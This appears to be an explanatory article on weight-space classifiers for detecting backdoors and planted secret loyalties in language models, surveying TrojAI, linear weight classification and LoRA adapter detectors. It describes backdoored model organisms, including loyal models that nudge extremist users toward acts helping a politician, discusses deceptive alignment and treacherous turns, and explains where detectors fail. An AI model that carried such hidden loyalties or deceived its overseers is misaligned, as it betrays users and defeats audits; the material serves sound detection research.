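# Could classifiers that read model weights detect hidden objectives in frontier AI models?

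## What is a weight-space classifier, and what would it look for in a frontier model?

A weight-space classifier is a machine-learning model that reads another model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and gives that model a label such as "clean" or "tampered". It does not need to run the other model. Researchers built such classifiers mainly to find backdoors, which are planted behaviors that stay dormant until a particular input appears. The classifiers work well enough on small networks to raise the question of whether one could find a concealed goal in a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

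Suppose an auditor has put thousands of test questions to a new model and the answers were fine. Someone with access to the training process may still have trained the model to favor a certain person or organization in particular situations, and the tests would reveal this only if one of them happened to present such a situation. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists three measures that AI companies could take against planted loyalties: guarding against anyone swapping the deployed model for another, tracking all the training data, and auditing the trained model. The audits would combine behavioral tests with white-box techniques, which use the model's internals. A weight-space classifier is an attractive white-box technique because an auditor who has the model's weights can use it without guessing which situations trigger the loyalty.

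### Weights, fine-tuning and backdoors

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers by which it multiplies the signals that pass between layers, and most of them are stored in large matrices. Weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

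Suppose an attacker can alter the training images for a network that reads traffic signs for a car. The attacker adds a small sticker to some of the stop signs and relabels those pictures as speed limit signs. The network still learns to read ordinary stop signs correctly, since nearly all its examples are ordinary, but it also learns to read a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. This is called a backdoor, or trojan, with the sticker as its trigger and the wrong reading as its payload. Tests on ordinary pictures won't expose it. The example goes back to BadNets, a 2017 attack that *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first backdoor in image classifiers. BadNets backdoors could also survive when someone else retrained the network for a new task. Attackers most often plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but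 an attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly.

### Training examples that are whole models

The classifier learns by ordinary supervised learning, but each labeled example is an entire neural network instead of, say, a picture. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) writes the data as pairs (f, y), where f is a network and y is 1 if it contains a trojan, or backdoor, and 0 otherwise. A detector h takes f and predicts y. To build h, a researcher trains many small networks, plants backdoors in about half of them, and adjusts h until its predictions match the labels. The researcher then tests h on networks that were not in the training set. A stricter test uses backdoors planted by a method that was absent from the training examples.

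Training a weight-space classifier takes a lot of networks. Mazeika and colleagues trained 3,000 for one track of their competition and used a third of them as training examples. Across all tracks they trained 8,000, which filled more than 60 gigabytes even though they were small image classifiers for things like handwritten digits and traffic signs.

Weight-space classifiers are also called meta-classifiers, though that term covers a slightly wider family. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), an early and influential example, also trained a classifier on clean and trojaned networks. But it assumed only black-box access to the network being examined, so its classifier had to use that network's outputs rather than its weights.

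The classifier learns whatever difference between the two groups of networks predicts the label, without being given a definition of a backdoor. This means nobody has to know the trigger, but the classifier may learn a difference that has nothing to do with backdoors. To prevent this, the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) banned several such shortcuts, including a counter, stored with some networks, of how many batches of training data they had processed. A classifier that relied on the counter could score very well in the competition and be useless outside it.

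The classifier usually returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a model counts as suspicious. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches two of the three backdoored models, so its true positive rate is 67%. It also wrongly flags one of the three clean models, so its false positive rate is 33%. A third measure, the AUC (AUROC in some papers), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. The backdoored model scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs here, so the AUC is 0.78. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would have an AUC of 1.0.

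A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms if bad models are rare. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector catches every backdoored model but also flags 1% of clean ones. Out of a thousand models, it will flag about eleven, and ten of those will be clean.

### Reading a weight difference

A large language model has billions of weights or more, far too many to use each one as a separate input to a classifier trained on only hundreds or thousands of examples. Researchers shrink the problem in two ways.

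If the auditor has a reference model, meaning a trusted model from which the examined one descends, one approach is to subtract its weights from the examined model's. The auditor can then study only what changed, which is called the weight difference and written ΔW.

The other is to replace each matrix with a few summary numbers, often computed from its singular values. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For example, a ΔW with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) stretches an input along (1, 1) by a factor of about 3.16 and sends an input along (1, −1) to zero, so its singular values are 3.16 and 0. A ΔW with rows (2, −1) and (1, 2) has entries of the same sizes, but it stretches every input by about 2.24, so its singular values are 2.24 and 2.24. The two changes are equally large overall, but the first lies entirely in one direction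 and the second is spread evenly over two. Summary numbers that measure this difference, such as the largest singular value's share of the total, are called spectral features. One reason to try them is that a crude rule, such as answering a certain phrase with a set sentence, might need only one or two directions, while fine-tuning on varied material would use more.

Many people fine-tune language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which makes ΔW simple from the start. A LoRA adapter leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adds ΔW = B × A, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The inner dimension that B and A share is the adapter's rank, and ΔW can have at most that many nonzero singular values. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full ΔW has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty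 Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used rank-16 adapters to plant loyalties in three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open language model.

### Four kinds of hidden behavior

A classifier would have to find different things depending on the kind of objective hidden in the model. A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behavior and the model does not reveal. A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that someone planted to favor a particular person or organization, called the principal. Lamerton and Roger place backdoors and loyalties on one spectrum, from a fixed trigger with a fixed response to a loyalty that can affect behavior in many situations. An objective that nobody planted should be considered separately from that spectrum because it differs in origin.

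| Hidden behavior | Origin | What activates it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | Planted | One specific input feature | One specific response |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Planted | A private condition, which many different inputs can meet | Varied responses that favor the principal |
| Broad secret loyalty | Planted | Any of a wide range of situations | Whatever would help the principal there |
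| Objective that arises in training | Nobody planted it | Possibly signs that training or oversight is over, possibly nothing sharp | Unknown in advance |

Lamerton and Roger built examples of the first two. Their backdoored model responded to the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" with a declaration of love for a certain politician. Their narrowly loyal models had no trigger phrase. If a user showed extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The backdoor took hold within about 900 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations and even then appeared in only about 70% of the cases where it should have. Researchers deliberately train models like these, called model organisms, to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods. Lamerton and Roger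 tested only black-box audits and left white-box methods to others.

A broad loyalty would be harder to describe and even harder to detect. The person who plants it doesn't have to decide in advance what the model should do. The model would have to infer from the situation what serves the principal.

The best-known version of the unplanted case is deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system performs well on its training objective because it is in training, and behaves otherwise when there are clues that training is over. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) compares these clues to a backdoor's trigger, the deceptive model to the backdoored one, and a robustly aligned model, which goes on behaving well, to the original model. For a weight-space classifier, this last comparison is the weakest. A backdoored model often has a clean original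 that an auditor could subtract, but if ordinary training produced the deceptive model, a well-behaved counterpart may never have existed.

Even simple triggers can't always be clearly divided into planted and unplanted. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that networks acquire from accidental patterns in their data, such as cows that always stand on grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers. So some networks labeled "clean" in a classifier's training set may have trigger-like flaws.

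### Where the idea came from

Much of the work on detecting backdoors grew out of TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, called for proposals that May and started work in 2020. Organizations often get their models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see the training data, so TrojAI concentrated on inspecting the finished model. With the National Institute of Standards and Technology, it ran public challenge rounds in which teams had to sort clean models from those with backdoors, also called trojans. The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and moved on to text, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detection. They reached large language models only after Meta had released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. IARPA extended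 the program in 2022, partly to work on removing trojans as well as finding them.

The program produced two families of detectors. Weight analysis, which includes weight-space classifiers, looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters. Trigger inversion works backward to reconstruct the trigger. In the program's final report, Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis is fast and best suited to smaller models with a reference set for comparison, but much weaker on large models.

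TrojAI was about sabotage. Safety researchers introduced the idea that trojans could also stand in for an AI system's own concealed goals, and Dan Hendrycks was involved in most of the early writing on it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which he wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, grouped backdoors and unexpected dangerous capabilities together as "hidden model functionality". The paper proposed contests between attackers and auditors as a way to ground research on hidden functionality in general. It also suggested planting known flaws to check that detectors work, and predicting a model's capabilities from its weights alone. Together, these suggestions come close to a weight-space classifier for hidden objectives.

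The paper was written for an academic audience and left its most extreme worries implicit. Hendrycks was more explicit in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter in October 2021. He wrote that research on hidden functionality would help avoid "treacherous turns", in which an AI system cooperates only until it can no longer be stopped. He called backdoors "a potentially useful related problem", since both involve a latent and sudden change in behavior. This appears to be the earliest explicit statement of the analogy, though others may well have made it informally before. In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika called trojans "a microcosm for studying treacherous turns" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. By that summer, the website of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest with $50,000 in prizes at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, went further and described trojans as the closest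 modern analogue of treacherous turns.

Doubts about the idea are nearly as old, and some came from the same people. In a 2022 post, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside listed the objections that existing trojans mostly flip a predicted category, and that real hidden behavior might be more complex and hidden in a very different way. In *EIS VIII An Engineer's Understanding of Deception*, Stephen Casper (2023) argued that deception and trojans pose much the same debugging problem, because both are failures whose triggers are hard to find during development. But he noted that people usually plant trojans by poisoning data, which is not how deception would arise. A reader, Charlie Steiner, added that a deceptive system might gain power gradually instead of waiting for one trigger. Steiner also said that training a classifier on many trojaned and clean models seemed to work pretty well for trojans.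 Casper agreed, but thought the method "difficult to scale".

Researchers connected with TrojAI tried to produce a treacherous turn without implanting it. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their experiments with agents that learn by trial and error in simple simulated worlds. A highly simplified treacherous turn appeared under standard training in one of these worlds, but attempts to produce a more general form failed. The researchers could produce the behavior reliably only by training it in with trojan techniques. A classifier trained on such agents would again be learning from trojans, so its success would be little evidence that it could detect treachery that arises on its own.

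Detecting hidden loyalties in a frontier model is harder than detecting a backdoor that makes a model misread stop signs with stickers on them, for three reasons. First, there are few labeled examples, because a laboratory can train a thousand digit classifiers and plant backdoors in half of them but cannot do the same with frontier models. Second, each frontier model is one of a kind, so there is no population of similar models to show which patterns in its weights are unusual. Third, a learned objective may not mark the weights as a simple trigger does, since it could draw on abilities the model needs for its ordinary work.

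## How do these classifiers find trojans in small networks?

One of the most successful weight-space classifiers is also one of the simplest. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) treat each network as a point whose coordinates are its parameters, then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find a flat boundary between clean and backdoored networks. The boundary separates the two on most of the benchmarks they tried. Most of the method consists of preparing the weights for the regression.

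### From a list of weights to a score

The method needs many labeled networks with the same architecture, that is, the same layers in the same arrangement. It treats each network as a set of tensors, which are blocks of parameters such as one layer's weight matrix. A few tensors may differ in size between networks, for example the last layer when the networks sort pictures into different numbers of classes, and the method ignores those. The rest go through six steps:

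1. Flatten each network's parameters into one long list, always in the same order, so that the kth number comes from the same position in every network.
2. If all the networks started from one reference model, subtract its parameters W₀, which leaves ΔW = W − W₀.
3. Normalize each tensor by dividing it by its standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely its values spread: Z = ΔW / SD(ΔW).
4. Fit a separate logistic regression to each tensor, test it on networks held back from the fitting, and keep the 25 tensors with the best average AUC.
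5. Score every weight k in those tensors by how well it separates the two classes on its own, σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|, and keep the 1,000 weights with the highest scores.
6. Fit a final logistic regression to those 1,000 numbers.

The final regression turns the 1,000 numbers, written z, into a probability that the network has a backdoor:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·z + b))

Here a is a list of 1,000 coefficients and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing a and b to minimize the cross-entropy over the N training networks,

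L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. L is small when the backdoored networks get a high p and the clean ones a low p. It grows very large if the classifier is confident and wrong.

Steps 4 and 5 reduce tens or hundreds of millions of parameters to few enough that a classifier can learn from a few hundred training networks. Choosing tensors first also keeps large tensors from crowding out small ones. A normalization layer with 64 values might hold the best evidence, but a word embedding table with 20 million values could otherwise push it out of the top 1,000.

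Suppose four networks descend from the same reference model and one tensor has only four weights. The table gives the change in each weight, in thousandths, before and after normalization.

| Network | ΔW | SD | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 1, 7, −1, −7 | 5 | 0.2, 1.4, −0.2, −1.4 |
| Clean 2 | 10, −70, −10, 70 | 50 | 0.2, −1.4, −0.2, 1.4 |
| Backdoored 1 | 7, 1, −7, −1 | 5 | 1.4, 0.2, −1.4, −0.2 |
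| Backdoored 2 | 7, −1, −7, 1 | 5 | 1.4, −0.2, −1.4, 0.2 |

Before normalization, the first weight is useless. It is 7 in both backdoored networks, which lies between the clean values of 1 and 10, so its AUC is 0.5. This happens because fine-tuning changed the second clean network ten times as much as the others, perhaps because of a higher learning rate. After normalization, the weight is 1.4 in the backdoored networks and 0.2 in the clean ones, so its AUC is 1 and its σ is 0.5, the highest possible σ. The third weight is always lower in the backdoored networks, so its AUC is 0. Its σ is also 0.5, because a reliable difference is equally useful in either direction. The second and fourth weights have an AUC of 0.5 and a σ of 0, so the method would drop them. With coefficients of 2 and −2 on the two remaining weights and b = −3.2, the regression gives both clean networks a probability of 8%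 and both backdoored ones 92%.

Subtracting the reference model would not help by itself, because it shifts every network by the same amount, and any boundary that separates the classes afterwards could be shifted back to separate the original weights. Huster and colleagues found that subtraction helped mainly in combination with normalization. This is probably because a fine-tuned network's weights are mostly the reference model's weights, so dividing them by their spread would hardly correct for how much fine-tuning changed each network. Dividing ΔW by its own spread does correct for this. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in one TrojAI round on object detection and from 0.97 to 0.90 in another on question answering.

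### Reordered neurons

Step 1 assumes that the same position means the same thing in every network. This is roughly true if the networks all started from one pretrained model, but not if each started from its own random weights.

A tiny network might have one input x and two hidden units, the neurons between input and output. The first unit multiplies x by 2, replaces a negative result with zero, and passes the result on with a weight of 3. The second multiplies x by −5, also replaces a negative result with zero, and passes the result on with a weight of 1. The output is 3·max(0, 2x) + 1·max(0, −5x), and the flattened weights are (2, −5, 3, 1). Swapping the two units, along with their connections, only reorders the terms in the sum, so the network computes the same function. However, its flattened weights become (−5, 2, 1, 3), which differ from the original weights in every position.

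The units in a hidden layer of 100 can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways without changing what the network computes, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of these orderings. A classifier that looked at the 17th weight of each network would therefore be comparing weights with unrelated roles.

Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the values within each tensor. In the example, both versions become (−5, 2) for the incoming weights and (1, 3) for the outgoing ones. Sorting loses track of which incoming weight belongs with which outgoing weight, so some networks that compute different functions also end up with identical lists. The sorted lists still describe in detail how the values in each tensor are distributed. In a tensor with a million weights, for instance, the 990,000th value after sorting is the 99th percentile. Huster and colleagues also tried subtler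 ways of aligning the networks, but none reliably beat sorting.

They tested this on the 2022 challenge data from Mazeika and colleagues, which has 250 labeled networks for each of four image tasks, all trained from random weights. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that classify traffic signs. On a third task it rose from 0.71 to 1.0, and on the fourth it was 1.0 with or without sorting. The contest's test labels were not public, so these figures come from repeatedly holding out a tenth of the labeled networks. That is only 25 networks at a time, though averaging over several trials partly compensates for the small sample.

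For fine-tuned networks, sorting mostly discards useful information. In TrojAI's round 11, on image recognition, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the sorted and unsorted versions tied at 0.99 on that round's official test. In the question-answering round, sorting lowered the official score from 0.97 to 0.81.

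The unsorted method sometimes works on networks trained from random weights. It scored 1.00 and 0.89 on two TrojAI rounds that used game-playing agents trained this way. This may be because a backdoor sometimes shifts most of the weights in a tensor in the same direction, which makes it detectable at any position.

A more ambitious solution is a neural network whose output cannot depend on the order of the hidden units. Reese and colleagues describe one that SRI International, a TrojAI contractor, built. On networks that detect malicious PDF files, it scored 0.80 when given the raw weights, against 0.67 when given only histograms of weights and singular values. But the raw-weight version needs so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights were too much for a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes. Those ten layers together hold fewer weights than a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in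 a language model.

### Results in the TrojAI rounds

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the official tests on networks that the contestants never saw. Most contestants adapted their detectors to each round, while Huster and colleagues used one method throughout. The table compares that method's AUC with the best competing entry's. It also includes a related method from a team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), for which Reese and colleagues report results from rounds 12 to 18. The ICSI team computed summary statistics for each layer, such as extremes, norms and singular values, and trained an ordinary classifier on them.

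| Round | Task | Training networks per architecture | Linear classifier | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 96 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | about 40 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 119 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 40 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
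| 16 | Game-playing agents | 111 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

On five of the six rounds, the linear classifier scored between 0.89 and 1.00, a strong result for a method that uses no knowledge of images or language. Its probabilities are less reliable than its rankings. In round 16, it could rank the networks in roughly the right order of suspicion, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, the same as assigning every network a 50% probability, so its probabilities were of little use.

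On round 13 it did no better than guessing, and its cross-entropy of 1.14 was much worse than that of a detector that always answers "50%". Huster and colleagues attribute this to the training and test networks coming from different distributions and having different triggers. But the round was also unusual because it was designed to study two questions, listed on NIST's design page, *object-detection-feb2023*: how detectors cope with several kinds of images, from synthetic street scenes to aerial photographs, and how a network's spare capacity (room beyond what its task requires) affects detection. When the round opened, Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told contestants that these networks had more spare capacity than networks trained on COCO, the image collection used for round 10.

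The round doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but the other results help a little. A shortage of training examples can't fully explain the result, since round 15 had about as many per architecture and the classifier scored 0.97 there. The ICSI team's statistics reached 0.75, so the weights still carried some signal of the backdoors that the linear classifier must have missed. This fits the idea that it had learned the wrong pattern from the training networks. But the same statistics scored far higher on rounds 14 to 16, so spare capacity may also have weakened the signal. The best entry scored 0.93 and relied on a form of trigger inversion.

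The method generally needs about 50 training networks for each architecture, partly because with only a few, many irrelevant weights would separate the clean networks from the backdoored ones by luck. With five clean and five backdoored networks, a weight that has nothing to do with the backdoor has a 2 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly, so about 800,000 weights in a network with 100 million would do so. With twenty training networks, about 1,100 would, which is still more than the 1,000 weights the method keeps. With forty, a perfect separation by luck becomes very unlikely, though weaker coincidences remain.

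Round 9 had too few examples. It combined three language tasks with three architectures, and each of the nine combinations needed its own classifier. The 210 training networks provided only about 23 examples per classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After the organizers released the test networks, Huster and colleagues added them to the training set and evaluated the classifiers on a third set. All nine then scored at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. This was an improvement, but it was still well below the 0.97 that the method achieved in round 15 with only 40 examples per architecture, so the shortage of examples evidently wasn't the only problem.

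### What the classifier picks up

Huster and colleagues tested whether backdoored networks from round 11 had larger weights than clean ones, which they might need in order to react strongly to a small trigger. They measured each tensor's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The average norms of clean and backdoored networks overlapped so much that a detector based on them was right 50% of the time, the same as chance. But a random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified 64% of unseen networks correctly when given every tensor's norm separately. Some pattern across the tensors therefore carries information about the backdoor, but the researchers could not explain why.

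Researchers have a good explanation for one special case, backdoors that send any input with the trigger to a single class. Reese and colleagues describe work on these at the University of California San Diego. In the last layer, each class has a row of weights for scoring an input's features. The target class must score high for nearly any combination of features when the trigger is present, so positive weights pile up in its row. This happens when the features can't be negative, as in most common architectures. The detector adds up each row and looks for an outlier. If four rows sum to 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.2, for example, the gap between the last two is 2.1 and the whole range is 2.3. The ratio, 0.91, is close to its maximum of 1, so the fourth class looks suspicious. This check wouldn't work on a secret loyalty, because a secret loyalty doesn't map everything to one fixed class.

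The linear classifier can also recognize triggers it has not seen. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Some had a checkerboard trigger and some had a faint watermark. The researchers trained the classifier on clean networks and networks with one trigger, then tested it on other clean networks and networks with the other trigger. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorting, and mostly below 0.5 without it.

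So the classifier had not simply memorized what one particular trigger does to the weights. It probably found a statistical side effect of training a network on poisoned data. It can't have learned to recognize the mechanism that detects the trigger, because sorting destroys all information about which neurons connect to which. Looking for this side effect could help detect unfamiliar triggers, but a hidden objective that came about through some other kind of training might not produce it. The test was also easy in some respects, because the same researchers planted both triggers in small networks trained for the same task.

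Another experiment suggests that detectors respond more to the planting of a trojan than to the behavior it causes. In round 15, TrojAI's evaluators ran every submitted detector, including ones that don't analyze weights, on leftover networks whose triggers usually failed to work. The AUC fell by less than 0.05 for half of the detectors. In a similar test on language models in a later round, however, one of the best detectors fell to roughly chance.

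If detectors rely on side effects of training, ordinary training choices should also confuse them. Reese and colleagues found this across many rounds and types of detector. Changing the source dataset usually made little difference, but the number of passes through the training data, the batch size and the learning rate often mattered. In round 6, for example, the better detectors correctly classified 89% of the networks trained for fewer than 94 passes and 81% of those trained for longer. Detectors also tended to specialize. When the evaluators tested entries from three early image rounds on the networks from the other two, many that had done well on their own round did badly. Some later entries from one team transferred better.

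### Why larger networks are harder

In the final TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues attribute the weakness of weight analysis on large networks mainly to spare capacity. A network that needs all its capacity for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so planting one changes the weights conspicuously. If the network has many more parameters than it needs, the same backdoor can be planted through tiny changes to many weights.

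Suppose a trigger has to raise a neuron's total input by 1, and each weight normally varies by about 0.001 between clean networks. If the attacker's training spreads the change over 100 connections, each weight shifts by 0.01, ten times the normal variation. If it spreads the change over 10,000 connections, each weight shifts by 0.0001, a tenth of the normal variation, and no single weight looks unusual. A linear classifier could still add up thousands of these small shifts, but it would need many labeled networks to learn which direction each weight should shift.

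The direct evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, the ICSI team's detection accuracy fell as the networks got larger. Reese and colleagues caution that larger networks also produce more features, so the detector needs more examples to avoid overfitting, and that architectures differ in how clearly they show a backdoor. In round 9, Huster and colleagues found question-answering backdoors harder to detect in RoBERTa than in DistilBERT and Electra, two simpler language models. This also fits the explanation, but it is a single comparison of three architectures. The high score on round 15 is only weak evidence against the explanation, since the language models there included compact ones such as MobileBERT and TinyRoBERTa.

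Backdoors may also be harder to detect in deep networks, because their changes to the weights can spread across many layers, whereas in shallow networks they tend to concentrate in a few. Compressing a network, by pruning its weights or storing them at lower precision, can also hide the marks of a backdoor or produce similar ones in a clean network.

It is unclear what the capacity argument implies for a frontier model. The argument depends on spare capacity, and the worst case that Reese and colleagues describe is a very large network with a simple task. A frontier model has an enormous number of parameters but also an enormous range of tasks. Even so, a single narrow loyalty might not need much capacity, because it is small next to everything else the model has learned. As a defense, Huster and colleagues propose not building networks much larger than their tasks require. That is feasible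 for a traffic-sign reader, but it is hard to see how a developer could do it for a general-purpose model.

The report's chapter on lessons learned calls the linear separation of clean and backdoored weights a viable approach, especially with sorting. But it also finds that performance falls when there are few training examples, and that models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters are outpacing the defenses. According to the report, TrojAI covered models above seven billion parameters only partly or not at all. Even on the smaller models in TrojAI's last language-model round, the submitted detectors stayed below an AUC of 0.6. Classifiers for LoRA adapters avoid part of this problem because they examine only the small ΔW that fine-tuning added.

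## How well do they work on fine-tuned language models?

Weight-space classifiers separate clean LoRA adapters from backdoored ones almost perfectly if their training examples include the same kind of attack. On unseen attacks, they range from nearly as good to no better than guessing, and an unfamiliar fine-tuning method can make them score clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Most of the evidence about language models with billions of parameters comes from adapters rather than whole models, because researchers can make adapters by the thousand.

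### Why adapters suit the method

Training even a few dozen large language models with known backdoors is expensive. TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024 had only 12 models, which Reese and colleagues considered too few to analyze. An adapter is far cheaper to train because training adjusts only the small matrices B and A. Sun, Cong and colleagues point out in *PEFTGuard* (2024) that a consumer-grade graphics processor is enough to do this.

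Adapters also avoid the problem of reordered neurons. All adapters for the same base model attach to the same frozen weights, so the number in row 10 and column 20 of ΔW changes the same connection in every one of them. This isn't true of B and A separately, because doubling a column of B and halving the matching row of A changes both matrices but leaves their product, ΔW, the same. A classifier that reads ΔW is unaffected by such differences, and ΔW has the same dimensions whatever the adapter's rank.

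There is also practical demand for such classifiers. By January 2024, users had shared more than 10,000 adapters on Hugging Face, a public repository for models. Someone who downloads an adapter usually can't see its training data but knows its base model, so they can compute ΔW exactly.

### Reading the whole weight difference

Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a library of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, and a classifier named PEFTGuard. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. For most combinations of base model, task and attack, PADBench has 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters. The triggers include a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. The responses are simple. For example, a backdoored sentiment classifier labels every triggered review positive, and other models reply with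 toxic text. The writing-style trigger is the closest to the private condition of a narrow secret loyalty because many different inputs can meet it, but the response is still fixed.

PEFTGuard reads the changes to a model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Most PADBench adapters change only two of the four weight matrices in each attention layer, the query and value projections. For Llama-2-7B, an open model with 32 layers, the input is therefore 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the matrices, shrinks this input before ordinary neural-network layers classify the adapter. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with averaging, accuracy on one task fell from 98% to 50%. Taking maximums instead gave 89%. The evidence therefore seems to lie in local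 details that averaging blurs.

On known attacks, PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98% and 100% across eleven combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B. It did about as well on six other language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The black-box meta-classifier from 2019 got 51% on an instruction-following task where PEFTGuard got 100%. PEFTGuard still reached 97% accuracy and an AUC of 0.995 when it was trained on 100 adapters instead of 360.

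These test sets are small for judging false alarms. Most had about 50 clean adapters, and a detector that flags none of 50 could still have a false positive rate of nearly 6%. In a repository with 10,000 clean adapters, that rate would produce almost 600 false alarms.

A classifier built for one input size can't process inputs of another size, so base models with different dimensions each need their own classifier and labeled adapters. Sun and colleagues shrank all inputs to a common size and found that detection still worked on the models in the training set, but they left open whether it would work on new models.

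### Summarizing the spectrum

Spectral detectors replace ΔW with a few numbers computed from its singular values. The table shows some of these numbers for the two small weight differences in the introduction.

| Summary number | Calculation | Singular values 3.16, 0 | Singular values 2.24, 2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Sum of the squares | 10 | 10 |
| Concentration | Largest value ÷ sum of all values | 1 | 0.5 |
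| Stable rank | Energy ÷ square of the largest value | 1 | 2 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ p log p, where p is each value's share of the sum | 0 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank | e raised to the entropy | 1 | 2 |

Energy measures the size of the change and is the same for both. The other four measure how many directions the change is spread across. Another common feature, kurtosis, is high when a few singular values are much larger than the rest.

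The detector in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses five such statistics: the largest singular value, the overall size of ΔW, concentration, entropy and kurtosis. An early version of the paper combined the attention projections of a single layer into five numbers. It tested 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B and reported 97% accuracy with fewer than 2% false positives. The latest version computes the five statistics separately for each of the four attention projections and feeds the resulting 20 numbers to a logistic regression. It covers three model families, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and reports 100% accuracy on adapters held out from training.

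The extra detail probably matters because no single statistic was the best indicator in all three families. In one comparison, averaged spectral statistics grouped adapters more by base model than by whether they were poisoned. This detector therefore needs a labeled set of adapters for each new model family, like PEFTGuard. The evidence was stronger in late layers than in early ones, while changing the rank between 8 and 32 made less difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues left other attack strategies and larger changes in the data to future work, so their perfect score applies only to known attacks.

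Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, designed a spectral detector specifically for unseen attacks. They reasoned that a classifier with access to raw weights might memorize the details of one attack, and that spectral features would make this harder. But they kept more structure than the earlier spectral detector by treating each attention head separately. Heads are parallel units within an attention layer, and each one owns a block of rows in the query and value matrices. If B_h contains the rows of B that belong to head h, the change to that head is

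ΔW_h = B_h × A

Z-PEFT never has to write out this large block. It factors B_h into Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A into Q₂R₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ have perpendicular columns of length one and R₁ and R₂ are small. Then

ΔW_h = Q₁ (R₁R₂ᵀ) Q₂ᵀ

and because Q₁ and Q₂ don't stretch anything, the nonzero singular values of the small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ are also those of ΔW_h.

The detector computes 16 numbers for each head's query change, value change and the sum of the two. These are the eight largest singular values, the five quantities in the table above, the square root of the energy, the sum of the singular values, and the kurtosis. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so an adapter becomes 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter. Because there are far more numbers than training adapters, the regression penalizes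 large coefficients to limit overfitting.

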